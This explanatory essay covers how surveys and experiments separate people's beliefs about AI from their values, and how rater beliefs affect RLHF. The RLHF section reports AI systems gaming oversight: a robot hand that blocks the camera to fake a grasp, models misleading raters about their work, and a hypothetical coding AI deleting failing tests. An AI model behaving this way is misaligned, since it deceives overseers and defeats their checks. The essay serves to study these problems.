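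The measured intrinsic values may also partly reflect beliefs about consequences. Lin chose an unknown company and explained how it would use the data so that participants would not imagine other consequences. A parent who still suspected that the company would sell information about their children would have an instrumental reason to refuse, but the experiment would count it as intrinsic. However, many participants called the request for this information "irrelevant" or "improper", which sounds more like an objection to the request itself than a fear of its consequences.

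Lin told participants how their data would affect their reward, but people who use AI products seldom know this. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, tested what people pay for privacy when they have to guess. They offered 603 Americans a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning £5. A statistical model set each person's price for the ticket from their answers to a survey. Half of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to risk, and the other half about their taste in films. Participants knew that a model would use their answers, but not how. For £0.10, they could hide their answers and get a standard price of £1.85 instead of a personal price of £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09.

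In the risk group, 31.1 percent paid to hide their answers, compared with 23.2 percent in the film group. Yet film tastes were nearly as useful to the model as attitudes to risk. Among participants who did not pay for privacy, 67 percent of the risk group but only 24 percent of the film group had made the right decision, meaning that their personal price was no higher than the standard one.

Bó and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people did not expect their taste in films to affect the price. This would be a capability belief, since it concerns what a model can infer from data that seem harmless. A regulator who looked only at how many people paid might conclude that they cared less about privacy for film data, although they may only have underestimated the model. The researchers can't rule out other explanations. Some participants may have been too confident that they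 could trick the model with false answers. In a later experiment, people also rated the risk questions as more sensitive than the film questions (3.51 versus 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 10), so a difference in what people value may explain part of the gap.

### Valuing AI safety without a survey

Economists can also put a dollar value on AI safety without asking the public about AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

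That would be the right amount to pay to remove the whole risk with certainty. Jones's model has separate inputs for the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and no amount of money could remove more than half of that risk. Spending one year's entire economic output would remove half of the removable part. He finds that the United States should then spend 15.8 percent of its output on reducing the risk every year for a decade, even if it places no value on future generations. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

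| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life. But Jones states the two separately, so someone who disagrees with him about the risk can change that number without changing the value of a life.

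The best amount can also be zero, for example if the risk is 0.1 percent or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in about a third of the runs. The case for spending therefore depends heavily on beliefs about AI and about whether safety work succeeds. Many experts would choose a higher risk than Jones did. In a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

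The $10 million figure also has limits. Agencies mostly use it for small risks, and a person who would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a chance 1,000 times as large. Jones partly allows for this, because in his model each dollar is harder to give up the less people have left. But he gives everyone the same value of life, so his calculation can't show whether some people care more about AI safety than others. It also leaves out goods such as privacy and human control, which people may value even if nobody's life is at stake.

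## Measuring and changing beliefs alongside choices

To separate Ben's beliefs from his values, the company can ask him how many errors he expects from the AI assistant. It can also show him evidence about the assistant and see whether his expectations and choice change together.

### Asking for a belief as a number

One person who calls AI "fairly accurate" may mean 70 percent and another 99 percent, so researchers who want to use beliefs in a calculation ask for a number. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, asked 1,736 German tax advisors what percentage of the core activities in four tax occupations could be automated in 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and asked them how likely they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to lose their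 own job to automation or AI within five years.

The question has to make clear what the number refers to. Brüll and colleagues compared the advisors' answers with figures from a German government research institute, which counts a task as automatable if a computer could do all of it with current technology. An advisor thinking of what a real office could automate would give a lower number without being wrong about the technology. The institute's figure for tax clerks was 100 percent, so nobody could overestimate it. The finding that employers underestimate automation is more convincing for auditors, because the institute's figure was only 57 percent and 89 percent of the advisors gave a lower one.

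The company could ask its staff, "If the assistant completed 1,000 tasks without approval, how many more would contain an error than if a person had approved each one?" It should give an example of an error, since Ben may be counting typing mistakes while Ana counts only errors that lose customers.

A count out of 1,000 also reduces rounding, which can badly distort the results. Suppose some employees expect errors to rise by 1 percentage point and others by 3. They all consider an error as bad as losing 100 minutes and have no objection on principle, so the first group switches at a saving of one minute per task and the second at three. If they round their beliefs to the nearest 5 points, they will report 0 and 5. The company will then find that 5 extra points of error go with only two extra minutes, and conclude that employees consider an error as bad as losing 40 minutes. It will also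 find that employees who reported no added errors still want to save a minute per task, which looks like an objection on principle.

Answers about the chance of an event can also be misread, because "50 percent" can mean "I have no idea". Suppose a man says there is a 50 percent chance that AI will escape human control, but opposes stricter rules. A researcher who takes the number literally may conclude that he hardly cares about losing control, when he has just never thought about how likely it is. The researcher can ask whether he meant even odds or was unsure. If he was unsure, he can give a range, as Manski suggests, and the researcher can report a range too. For example, if Ben expects between 10 and 20 added errors per 1,000 tasks and switches at two minutes, avoiding an error is worth between 100 and 200 minutes to him.

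### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers sometimes reward accurate answers so that respondents think harder rather than just express a mood. Battiston and colleagues picked one of their factual questions at random and paid 50 cents for a correct answer. One question asked whether language models work by prediction, by fixed rules or by copying the human brain. Only 24 percent correctly chose prediction, fewer than random guessing would produce, so many respondents seem to have held a mistaken belief rather than none.

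Rewarding a probability takes more care, because a prize for the closest answer can encourage people to exaggerate. One solution is to pay $1 minus the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. People then expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose Ben thinks the assistant has a 20 percent chance of passing an independent test next month. He can expect to earn an average of 84 cents if he says 20 percent, 80 cents if he says zero and 75 cents if he says 50 percent.

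Paying respondents for accurate predictions works only for events that researchers can check soon. They can't yet judge who is right about AI in 2035. Researchers could instead pay respondents for matching an expert forecast, but someone who thinks the experts are wrong would earn more by hiding that view. Paid answers may also reflect how much respondents value the money as well as what they believe, since $1 may be worth more to people in a future where AI has taken their job.

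### When a measured belief is not enough

A study of students shows how measuring beliefs can change an estimate of what people want, and why measuring them once may not be enough. The economists Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar asked New York University students how much they expected to earn with different majors and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then told the students what people with those majors actually earned, and asked both questions again.

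An example with two hypothetical students shows why they asked twice. Leo expects engineering to pay 20 percent more than history and says there is a 60 percent chance that he will choose it. Mia expects it to pay 10 percent more and puts her chance at 20 percent. If the students differed only in their expectations, the extra 10 points of expected pay would explain the whole 40-point gap between them. But when Mia learns that engineering pays 20 percent more, her chance rises only to 24 percent. Pay therefore explains four of the 40 points, and the rest comes from Leo liking engineering more than Mia does.

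Wiswall and Zafar (2015) found the same kind of error in their data. They report that students' tastes mattered most, and that ignoring the link between what students like and what they expect to earn exaggerates the role of earnings.

If beliefs about AI are tied to values in the same way, a pollster who measures those beliefs only once will attribute some of people's dislike of unsupervised machines to the errors they expect the machines to make. Comparing the same people's answers before and after they receive information removes the effect of any dislike that stays constant.

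### How an information experiment works

Vilfort and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers ask respondents what they believe, give a randomly chosen group a fact or forecast, and then measure everyone's beliefs again along with their choices. The comparison group may receive nothing or a different figure. In one study of American households, some people read a pessimistic forecaster's estimate of the chance of a recession and others read an optimistic forecaster's.

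Giving two groups different forecasts about AI has an advantage over giving only one group a forecast, because reading anything about AI may make people more anxious or more interested. If both groups read a forecast, that effect should be about the same in both, and the remaining difference between them should come from the forecasts' numbers.

Balla-Elliott describes the logic as a causal chain in which randomly assigned information changes a belief, and the belief changes the choice. The result is misleading if the information also affects choices by changing other beliefs or, as Vilfort and Zhang point out, by stirring emotions.

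Some of the tax advisors studied by Brüll and colleagues saw official figures only for advisors and auditors, but also raised their estimates for clerks and assistants. The researchers could see this because they had asked about all four occupations. A pollster who tells people that AI has become better at medicine should likewise ask what they now expect of AI in law and whether they think anyone can control AI.

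### Why the standard estimate favours people who change their minds

The usual estimation method is *two-stage least squares*, which in its simplest form divides the average change in people's choices by the average change in their beliefs. This method can produce the underestimates that Balla-Elliott found.

For example, a radiologist and a florist might read the same report about AI's accuracy. The radiologist has followed the subject for years, so her estimate of AI's accuracy rises by only 1 point. But because her work depends on that accuracy, the one-point rise increases her support for letting AI act alone by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The florist's estimate rises by 9 points, and each point increases his support by 2, for a total of 18. On average, their support rises by 14 points and their estimates by 5, so the method gives an effect of 2.8 per point. The true average of their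 two effects, 10 and 2, is 6.

Balla-Elliott's alternative estimates the effect separately among people whose beliefs respond by similar amounts, then averages the results so that everyone counts equally. Like any method, it can't show how a belief affects people who don't change it. It also needs more data or stronger assumptions. For example, if the comparison group receives no information, researchers also have to ask people how sure they were of their original estimate.

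The standard estimate can also be too large. When a company announces that errors will rise by 5 per 1,000 tasks, people who expected a rise of 20 should revise down and people who expected 1 should revise up. Vilfort and Zhang show that some common formulas then give certain people a negative weight, so a stronger effect on them makes the overall estimate smaller. When they corrected this in a study of business managers' economic expectations, three of the estimates shrank to between one-third and two-thirds of their original size.

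### Changing beliefs about AI and the environment

Few experiments with AI follow the whole procedure. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts said that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and the other two said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message came either from a scientist or from a news article, but the source made little difference.

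Respondents then rated AI's likely effect on the environment and their support for two policies on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each message changed the average answer compared with people who had read nothing.

| | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
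| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

If the texts affected policy views only through the belief in the first row, a given change in belief should have about the same effect whichever text caused it. The regulation results fit this well. Support changed by about 0.2 points for each point of change in belief after both texts, although the positive text's effect was not statistically significant at the usual level. The subsidy results fit less well, since support changed by 0.75 points for each point of change in belief after the positive text and by 0.21 after the negative one.

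The positive text probably also influenced views on subsidies in another way. Brodeur and colleagues point out that it was about saving energy in buildings, which is also the purpose of the subsidy. Readers may have learned that AI-enabled heating works, whatever they thought about AI's overall effect on the environment. A researcher who used the subsidy answers to calculate how much people care about the environment would get a figure more than three times as high from readers of one text as from readers of the other.

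The experiment also shows that people can understand a text without fully believing it. When respondents rated the effect of AI "according to the text", the averages were above +70 for the positive texts and below −70 for the negative ones. Their own beliefs averaged about +29 and −21, compared with +9 among people who had read nothing, so their beliefs moved only about a third of the way toward what they knew the text claimed. Many surveys include a comprehension check like this one, and a researcher who treated it as a measure of belief would greatly overestimate how much the information changed people's minds.

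Brodeur and colleagues measured beliefs only after the texts, so they can compare groups but can't tell whose beliefs changed. They also measured beliefs about energy, which may have little to do with beliefs about how capable AI is.

### Changing beliefs about AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

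Each statement included a promise of policies as well as a forecast about jobs, so readers may have responded to the promise and not to the forecast. The results therefore don't establish that people demand action when they expect AI to destroy jobs. The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. They may have changed what people expected for the country as a whole, but the researchers asked about that only before people read the statements.

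People who read a statement also had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Younger, less educated and poorer respondents were more likely to give up there. Stantcheva (2022), in *How to Run Surveys*, warns that dropouts bias results unless people drop out at random. Battiston and colleagues reweighted their data to make the groups more alike and got slightly stronger effects, which suggests that differences in the characteristics they measured don't explain the results.

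About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey, which showed no remaining differences between the groups. This matters a lot to a politician who hopes to win people over with a speech, but less to a researcher who wants to know how strongly a belief affects a choice. The researcher can measure the choice before the belief fades, even if it lasts only ten minutes.

They also describe an unpublished 2025 study by Massimo Anelli and others that comes closer to changing beliefs about what AI can do. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video changed their support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A demonstration is harder to dismiss than a percentage, but it may also frighten people, and fear would affect their answers whether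 or not their beliefs became more accurate.

In a registered trial titled *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economic idea. The trial therefore tests whether economic lessons change people's views, not whether news about AI's abilities does, so it will add less to this question than its title suggests. As of late October, the registry listed no results.

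Half of the trial's participants see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions about jobs and policy, and the others see the same questions without them. If the two groups answer differently, a reminder of AI is enough to change people's answers. In a study that compares people who read facts with people who read nothing, researchers could easily mistake this effect for the effect of the facts.

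### What it means when nothing changes

An experiment may find no effect on policy support because the information it gave people did not change their beliefs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study of 2,440 Americans by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, respondents read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were given no date. Their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed.

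But their views on when jobs would disappear hardly changed either. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, which the researchers suggest may be because it seemed more credible than the earlier dates. The study is good evidence that one paragraph about experts won't persuade people that AI is about to take their jobs, but it can't show what policies they would want if they were persuaded.

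In the German study, by contrast, beliefs did change. Advisors who saw the official figures for all four occupations raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Their hiring and firing plans and the number of vacancies they advertised stayed the same, which is a more informative null result. Their beliefs may still have mattered, since they expected higher revenue and profits and planned more training. Brüll and colleagues argue that, because fees for tax advice in Germany are largely fixed, firms expect clerks with better tools to serve more clients. Such a firm may need fewer clerks for its existing work but more for the new clients.

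Yes-or-no questions can hide an effect too. When Ben half believed the company's figure, his total rose from −1 to −0.25 minutes per task, but he still answered "no". A survey of people like Ben would show a large change in beliefs and no change in support, even though slightly better evidence would have led them all to answer "yes". A scale from strong opposition to strong support would have shown their opposition weakening.

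People can also react in opposite ways to news of a more capable AI and leave the average unchanged. Researchers can look for this by comparing groups they chose in advance, such as people who mainly hope for medical progress and people who mainly fear losing control.

### Asking what someone would have said

To avoid the expense of an experiment, pollsters often ask people whether a fact makes them more or less supportive of something. Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show why this works badly. In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". Most of them probably meant that they still supported Moore, not that the allegations had increased their support.

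People who already want AI regulation will tend to answer "more" to a question such as "Does AI's ability to diagnose cancer make you more or less supportive of AI regulation?" A pollster may then report that medical progress is turning the public against AI.

Graham and Coppock recommend a *counterfactual format* that asks separately for respondents' actual and hypothetical answers. In December 2019, they reminded 4,034 Americans that Donald Trump had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. Respondents rated their support for impeaching Trump from 1 to 7, then said how they would have answered if they did not know about the aid. Seventy-two percent gave the same answer both times, and the average difference was only 0.16 points.

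A pollster could first ask people how strongly they support a rule that a doctor must check every AI diagnosis. The pollster could then ask, "Imagine you had read an independent study showing that the AI misses half as many cancers as doctors do. How would you have answered?" People who would still want the rule may object on principle to unchecked AI diagnoses, or may think that the doctor and the AI together would make fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

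The format measures what people think would change their minds, and they can be wrong. Graham and Coppock compared it with randomised experiments and found it much more accurate than asking directly about change, but not perfect. They recommend combining the format with a randomised experiment where possible. Here, a randomly chosen half of the respondents would read the study about missed cancers before giving their first answer. Each group would then say how it would have answered in the other group's position. If people who have not read the study predict a large change, but the two groups' first answers are similar, the predictions are unreliable.

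People's predictions of how they would respond to more capable AI may be especially unreliable. People can fairly easily imagine not knowing about a phone call to Ukraine, but someone who has only used a clumsy chatbot may find it much harder to imagine trusting a machine that is better than their doctor.

### Finding both terms with two switching points

A researcher can also vary the stated benefit and error rate to estimate how much someone minds errors and how much they object on principle. Suppose the company tells another employee, Eva, that the assistant saves one minute per task, then raises the stated rate of added errors until she switches from supporting the assistant to opposing it. She switches at 0.5 percentage points, or 5 added errors per 1,000 tasks. When the assistant saves two minutes, she switches at 1.5 points.

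Let *w* be the number of minutes an error costs her, and *p* the size of her principled objection in minutes per task. In the formula for adding up values and beliefs, her total is zero at each switching point:

1 − 0.005 × *w* − *p* = 0

2 − 0.015 × *w* − *p* = 0

Her objection on principle is the same in both cases, so it disappears when the company subtracts one equation from the other, leaving 1 = 0.01 × *w*. Avoiding one error is therefore worth 100 minutes to her. At the first switching point, the errors offset half of the one minute saved. Her objection on principle offsets the other half-minute, so the fixed term in the formula is −0.5.

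The company can now predict how she will react to the real assistant. If it saves one minute and she expects 12 added errors per 1,000 tasks, her total is 1 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, and she will oppose it. She would support it if evidence convinced her that it adds fewer than five. If the company can't get the rate that low, it could try to address her other objection, perhaps by naming a manager who is responsible for the assistant's work. Without that objection, she would tolerate up to ten errors.

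These results assume, among other things, that Eva values the second minute saved as much as the first and that each added error bothers her as much as the last. If she values the second minute only half as much, the same two switching points mean that an error is as bad for her as losing 50 minutes and that her objection is worth 0.75 minutes. The company can check both assumptions by also offering a saving of three minutes. If the formula is right, Eva should then switch at 2.5 points.

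She must also believe the numbers. If she only half believed them, as Ben did, the results could be wrong in the same way. The company should ask how many errors she really expects at each switching point and use her answers in the equations.

Even then, *p* may reflect more than principle. It includes anything that lowers Eva's support by the same amount in both scenarios, such as a suspicion that the assistant will record her conversations. This suspicion is a belief about what the system does, and better evidence could remove it. The company could look for such beliefs with placebo questions, or state in both scenarios that the assistant records nothing and see whether *p* shrinks.

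Precise estimates require many questions. If the company raised the stated error rate in steps of half a point, it would know only that Eva switches somewhere between 0.5 and 1 point in one case and between 1.5 and 2 in the other. She could then lose anywhere from 67 to 200 minutes to an error. She might have a principled objection to an assistant that acts alone, equivalent to 40 seconds of her time, or she might like the idea. Steps of a tenth of a point would narrow these ranges a lot, but finding each switching point would take about five yes-or-no questions, even if every question halved the remaining range. Including the questions about beliefs, Eva would answer at least a dozen questions about one assistant, and a single careless answer could spoil the result.

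The company could reduce the burden on each employee by showing them only a few randomly chosen combinations of savings and error rates, and estimating the two terms for the staff as a whole. The company would then need many more people, and would learn the average objection but not whether everyone objects slightly or a few people object strongly.

Some people have no switching point. Dina would refuse even an error-free assistant if it saved only one minute, so the company would have to offer her savings of two and three minutes instead. Someone who refuses every offer may have an absolute objection, or may need a larger benefit than the company offered. The company should report the share of people who refuse every offer separately, because leaving them out would make the staff look more willing to trade than it is.

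The design works best for a system that researchers can test, such as an assistant that has already completed thousands of tasks. A pollster could use the same equations to estimate how many months of delay people would accept to reduce the chance of losing control of AI. But no test can establish that chance, so respondents would have little reason to accept the pollster's figure over their own.

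## Human feedback used to train AI systems

Developers face the same problem when they train AI on people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and a program fits a scoring rule, or *reward function*, to their choices. Developers then train the AI to score well under that rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach AI systems complex tasks, such as Atari games, without showing them the game score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

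A simulated robot hand trained with this method was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators wanted a hand that grasps things and honestly reported what they thought they saw, but they still rewarded the false grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed the evaluators' beliefs about what the hand was doing without changing their values.

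Wen and others found in 2024 that when people lacked the time or skill to check AI models' answers and programs, the models could mislead them into thinking the work was better than it was.

### Working back from a mistaken rating

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes accounting for a rater's mistaken belief when interpreting their feedback, without correcting the belief itself. If developers know that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only blocking the camera, they can treat the praise as approval of holding the ball, not as approval of blocking the camera.

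They describe whatever the AI does by its *features*, such as "holds the ball", each present to some degree. The rater has a value weight for each feature, and the value of the AI's behaviour is a weighted sum:

*true value = (weight 1 × true feature 1) + (weight 2 × true feature 2) + …*

The rater may not see everything the AI did, or may not understand it, so the feedback depends on the features the rater believes are present:

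*feedback = (weight 1 × believed feature 1) + (weight 2 × believed feature 2) + …*

This is close to the formula for the staff and their AI assistant. A principled objection can also be a feature, such as "acted without human approval". The developer knows the feedback and wants to find the true value. Lang and Forré first assume that the developer also knows both the true features and the believed ones, and lacks only the weights.

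In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Jumbled order | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories B and D have only two features, a jumbled order and moral lessons, and the only weights that fit both ratings are 2 for the order and −1 for the lessons. Story A's rating then implies a weight of −2 for rule-breaking, and story C's implies a weight of 1 for scariness. From these four ratings, a developer could predict how much Alice would like any story made of these features.

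### Two features that always seem to go together

Ratings don't always settle the weights. Suppose a company trains an AI to repair software. Raters care about whether the bug is gone and whether the program passes its tests, and they always believe that these two features occur together. They give 10 points to a repair that they think has both and 0 points to one that they think has neither. However many repairs they rate, the developer learns only that

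*weight on fixing the bug + weight on passing the tests = 10.*

Now suppose the AI can pass the tests by deleting the ones that fail. The table shows how much the raters would value this trick under three sets of weights that fit their feedback equally well.

| Weight on fixing the bug | Weight on passing the tests | Feedback if both seem present | True value of passing without fixing the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
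| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A developer who settles on the last row will train an AI to delete tests.

Lang and Forré call the remaining uncertainty about true values the *ambiguity*. To find it, one looks for changes to the weights that would leave all the feedback the same, such as moving three points from the bug to the tests, and works out how they would change the true value of anything the AI could do. In their notation,

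*ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V).*

Here *V* is the set of weights the developer considers possible, ker(*E*) is the set of changes to the weights that the feedback can't reveal, and Λ converts weights into true values.

The ambiguity disappears if the developer can scale and add the combinations of features that raters believe they have seen to get every combination the AI can actually produce. (In mathematical terms, the believed combinations *span* the possible ones.) In the software example, one more repair would be enough if raters notice that it passes the tests but leaves the bug. If they give it 1 point, passing the tests has a weight of 1 and fixing the bug has a weight of 9.

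Outside knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. If the company is sure that nobody cares about tests for their own sake, it can set their weight to zero, which leaves only the first row. The ambiguity would also disappear if the AI could never produce one feature without the other, because anything the AI could do would then have the same value in every row.

Feedback can show what raters value even if they misjudge some cases. In another example from Lang and Forré, a rater overlooks a security flaw in one piece of code but spots a flaw in another. The ratings still show how much the rater dislikes flaws, provided the developer knows which flaw the rater missed. If the rater never spots a flaw, the feedback could have come from a rater who likes flaws. So this kind of method can correct for faults that raters sometimes miss, but not for faults they never notice.

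### When nobody knows exactly what raters believe

No developer has a full list of the features that raters care about, let alone a record of what raters believed each time they gave feedback. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a substitute model of the rater would be good enough. A substitute *covers* the true model if, for any weights the rater might have, some weights in the substitute produce the same feedback and the same true values. If the substitute also has no ambiguity, a developer can fit it to the feedback and get the right values, even if its features differ from the rater's. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may have more.

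They illustrate this with a hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid only from below and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A substitute with a separate weight for every position could give one misplaced press a positive weight and its mirror image an equal negative weight. The two presses look identical from below, so these weights cancel out in the predicted feedback. Requiring mirror images to have equal weights removes this ambiguity.

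For real systems, they suggest using the internal activity of a capable AI model as the list of features, since researchers have found that they can often recover human concepts from this activity with a weighted sum. The developer would run the model on what the rater saw and find the weights that best predict the ratings. The developer would then run the model on the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights. In the robot hand example, the developer would first give the model only the misleading video, then the full record, which includes the hand's actual position.

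The assumption that a model's features match the rater's beliefs is most plausible when the rater only lacks information. If the rater has all the code but doesn't understand it, a capable model will detect bugs that the rater missed, and its features won't match the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, weaker version of it. They acknowledge that the instruction may change what the model writes without changing its internal activity, which could still represent the bug.

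Their paper is theoretical, and they consider this step its weakest assumption. They suggest testing the proposal first on simulated raters whose beliefs and values are already known. They also haven't worked out how large the errors become when a substitute only roughly covers the true model. Values may not be a weighted sum, since a security flaw matters much more in a program that handles money. For many tasks, developers could first try the simpler remedy of asking raters what they believe, for example by adding "Do you think the bug is gone?" to each rating.

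### Guessing what the AI will do next

A rater who sees exactly what an AI did can still misjudge what it is capable of. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car takes a short route along the edge of a cliff, and in the other, it takes a longer route well away from the cliff. The short route is better for an AI that will drive perfectly after training, but an AI that copies it imperfectly may go over the edge.

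Suppose a rater values arriving by the short route at 1, going over the cliff at −1 and taking the long route at 0. If she thinks the trained AI will stay on the road 90 percent of the time, the short route is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to her, so she prefers it. For a colleague with the same values who thinks the AI will stay on the road 40 percent of the time, the short route is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the colleague prefers the long route. A standard training method would assign the two raters different values.

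Some versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assume that raters judge only what happens in the clip they are shown. Others assume that raters compare each action with what a perfect AI would do. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that raters compare each action with what they imagine the AI would do. In an experiment with people, the researchers found that beliefs about an AI's capabilities significantly affected preferences, and that simple priming (exposing people to something that influences their later judgments) could change those beliefs.

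In the researchers' simulations, raters who assumed that the AI would act perfectly often produced worse results. Ideally, raters would have an accurate belief about how well the AI can perform once it has learned from their ratings. Nobody knows that in advance, and the researchers don't propose to calculate it. But a developer could at least tell raters how often earlier versions made serious mistakes after training.

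Developers can also change the question, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). When the question focused on how much a clip improved or worsened the AI's prospects, training on the answers produced a better reward function. A question about how far the AI's decisions fell short of the best possible ones did not help consistently.

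### Telling an AI agent what you want

People increasingly ask AI agents to act for them, so an agent has to learn what a particular person wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people communicate this better through instructions or through choices. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received their instructions. Both then predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs.

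The copy given the choices was right 74 percent of the time, the copy given the instructions 71 percent, and a copy given no information about the person 65 percent. The choices therefore improved accuracy by only 9 percentage points, and the instructions by only 6. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they did not come from the easy questions.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people find their preferences hard to describe. When Claude described each person based on their 13 choices, an agent using that description was right 73 percent of the time. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as the ones people wrote.

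Many participants couldn't tell which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent. When Ellis and Huang let participants pick which agent would act for them, 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

The experiment favoured choices because participants could see the odds and prizes of every lottery, so what they chose depended much less on private beliefs than most decisions do. A traveller might always pay extra for one airline because she wrongly thinks its cheaper rival cancels half its flights. An agent that learns from her bookings may conclude that she doesn't mind high prices, and keep overpaying. If she instead writes "get me there on time as cheaply as possible", the agent can combine her values with better information about cancellations. An agent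 could also learn from both her bookings and her instructions, and ask her when they conflict.

### Expecting AI to choose as you would

People also have beliefs about what an AI would choose on their behalf. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked participants to make decisions about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money and playing strategic games. Participants then predicted what the AI model GPT-4o would choose for a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

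In every situation, people's average prediction of the AI's choice was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had, although it had no information about their tastes. People with more experience of AI did not make better predictions.

A survey can be misleading when people wrongly assume that an AI shares their attitudes. Suppose a cautious saver and a gambler both say that an AI should be free to invest their money. If each expects it to share their own attitude to risk, they agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the AI.

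He and colleagues also show that a better AI can leave such people worse off. Suppose a busy person's rule of thumb typically misses their ideal decision by 10 units. An AI misses it by 21, but the person believes it misses by only half as much, so they expect a miss of 10.5 and keep using their own rule. When a new version misses by 19, they expect a miss of 9.5 and let the AI decide, which leaves them almost twice as far from their ideal decision as before.

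### What people ask for in their own words

Open questions let people raise concerns that pollsters did not anticipate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who described in a few sentences how an AI language model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent of respondents, while fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value.

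But they meant different things by truth. Most asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus. A few wanted it to tell them unpopular truths and ignore political correctness. An AI that defers to experts would satisfy some of these people but seem censored to others.

Many requests seem to reflect people's experience of AI's failures, or news about them. Respondents told the AI to admit when it was unsure and not to make up answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that this insistence on facts may come from frustration with *hallucinations*, the false statements that AI models present as true. They add that people may not mention things they want but already get. If so, fewer people would mention truthfulness once AI became more reliable, even if they valued it just as much.

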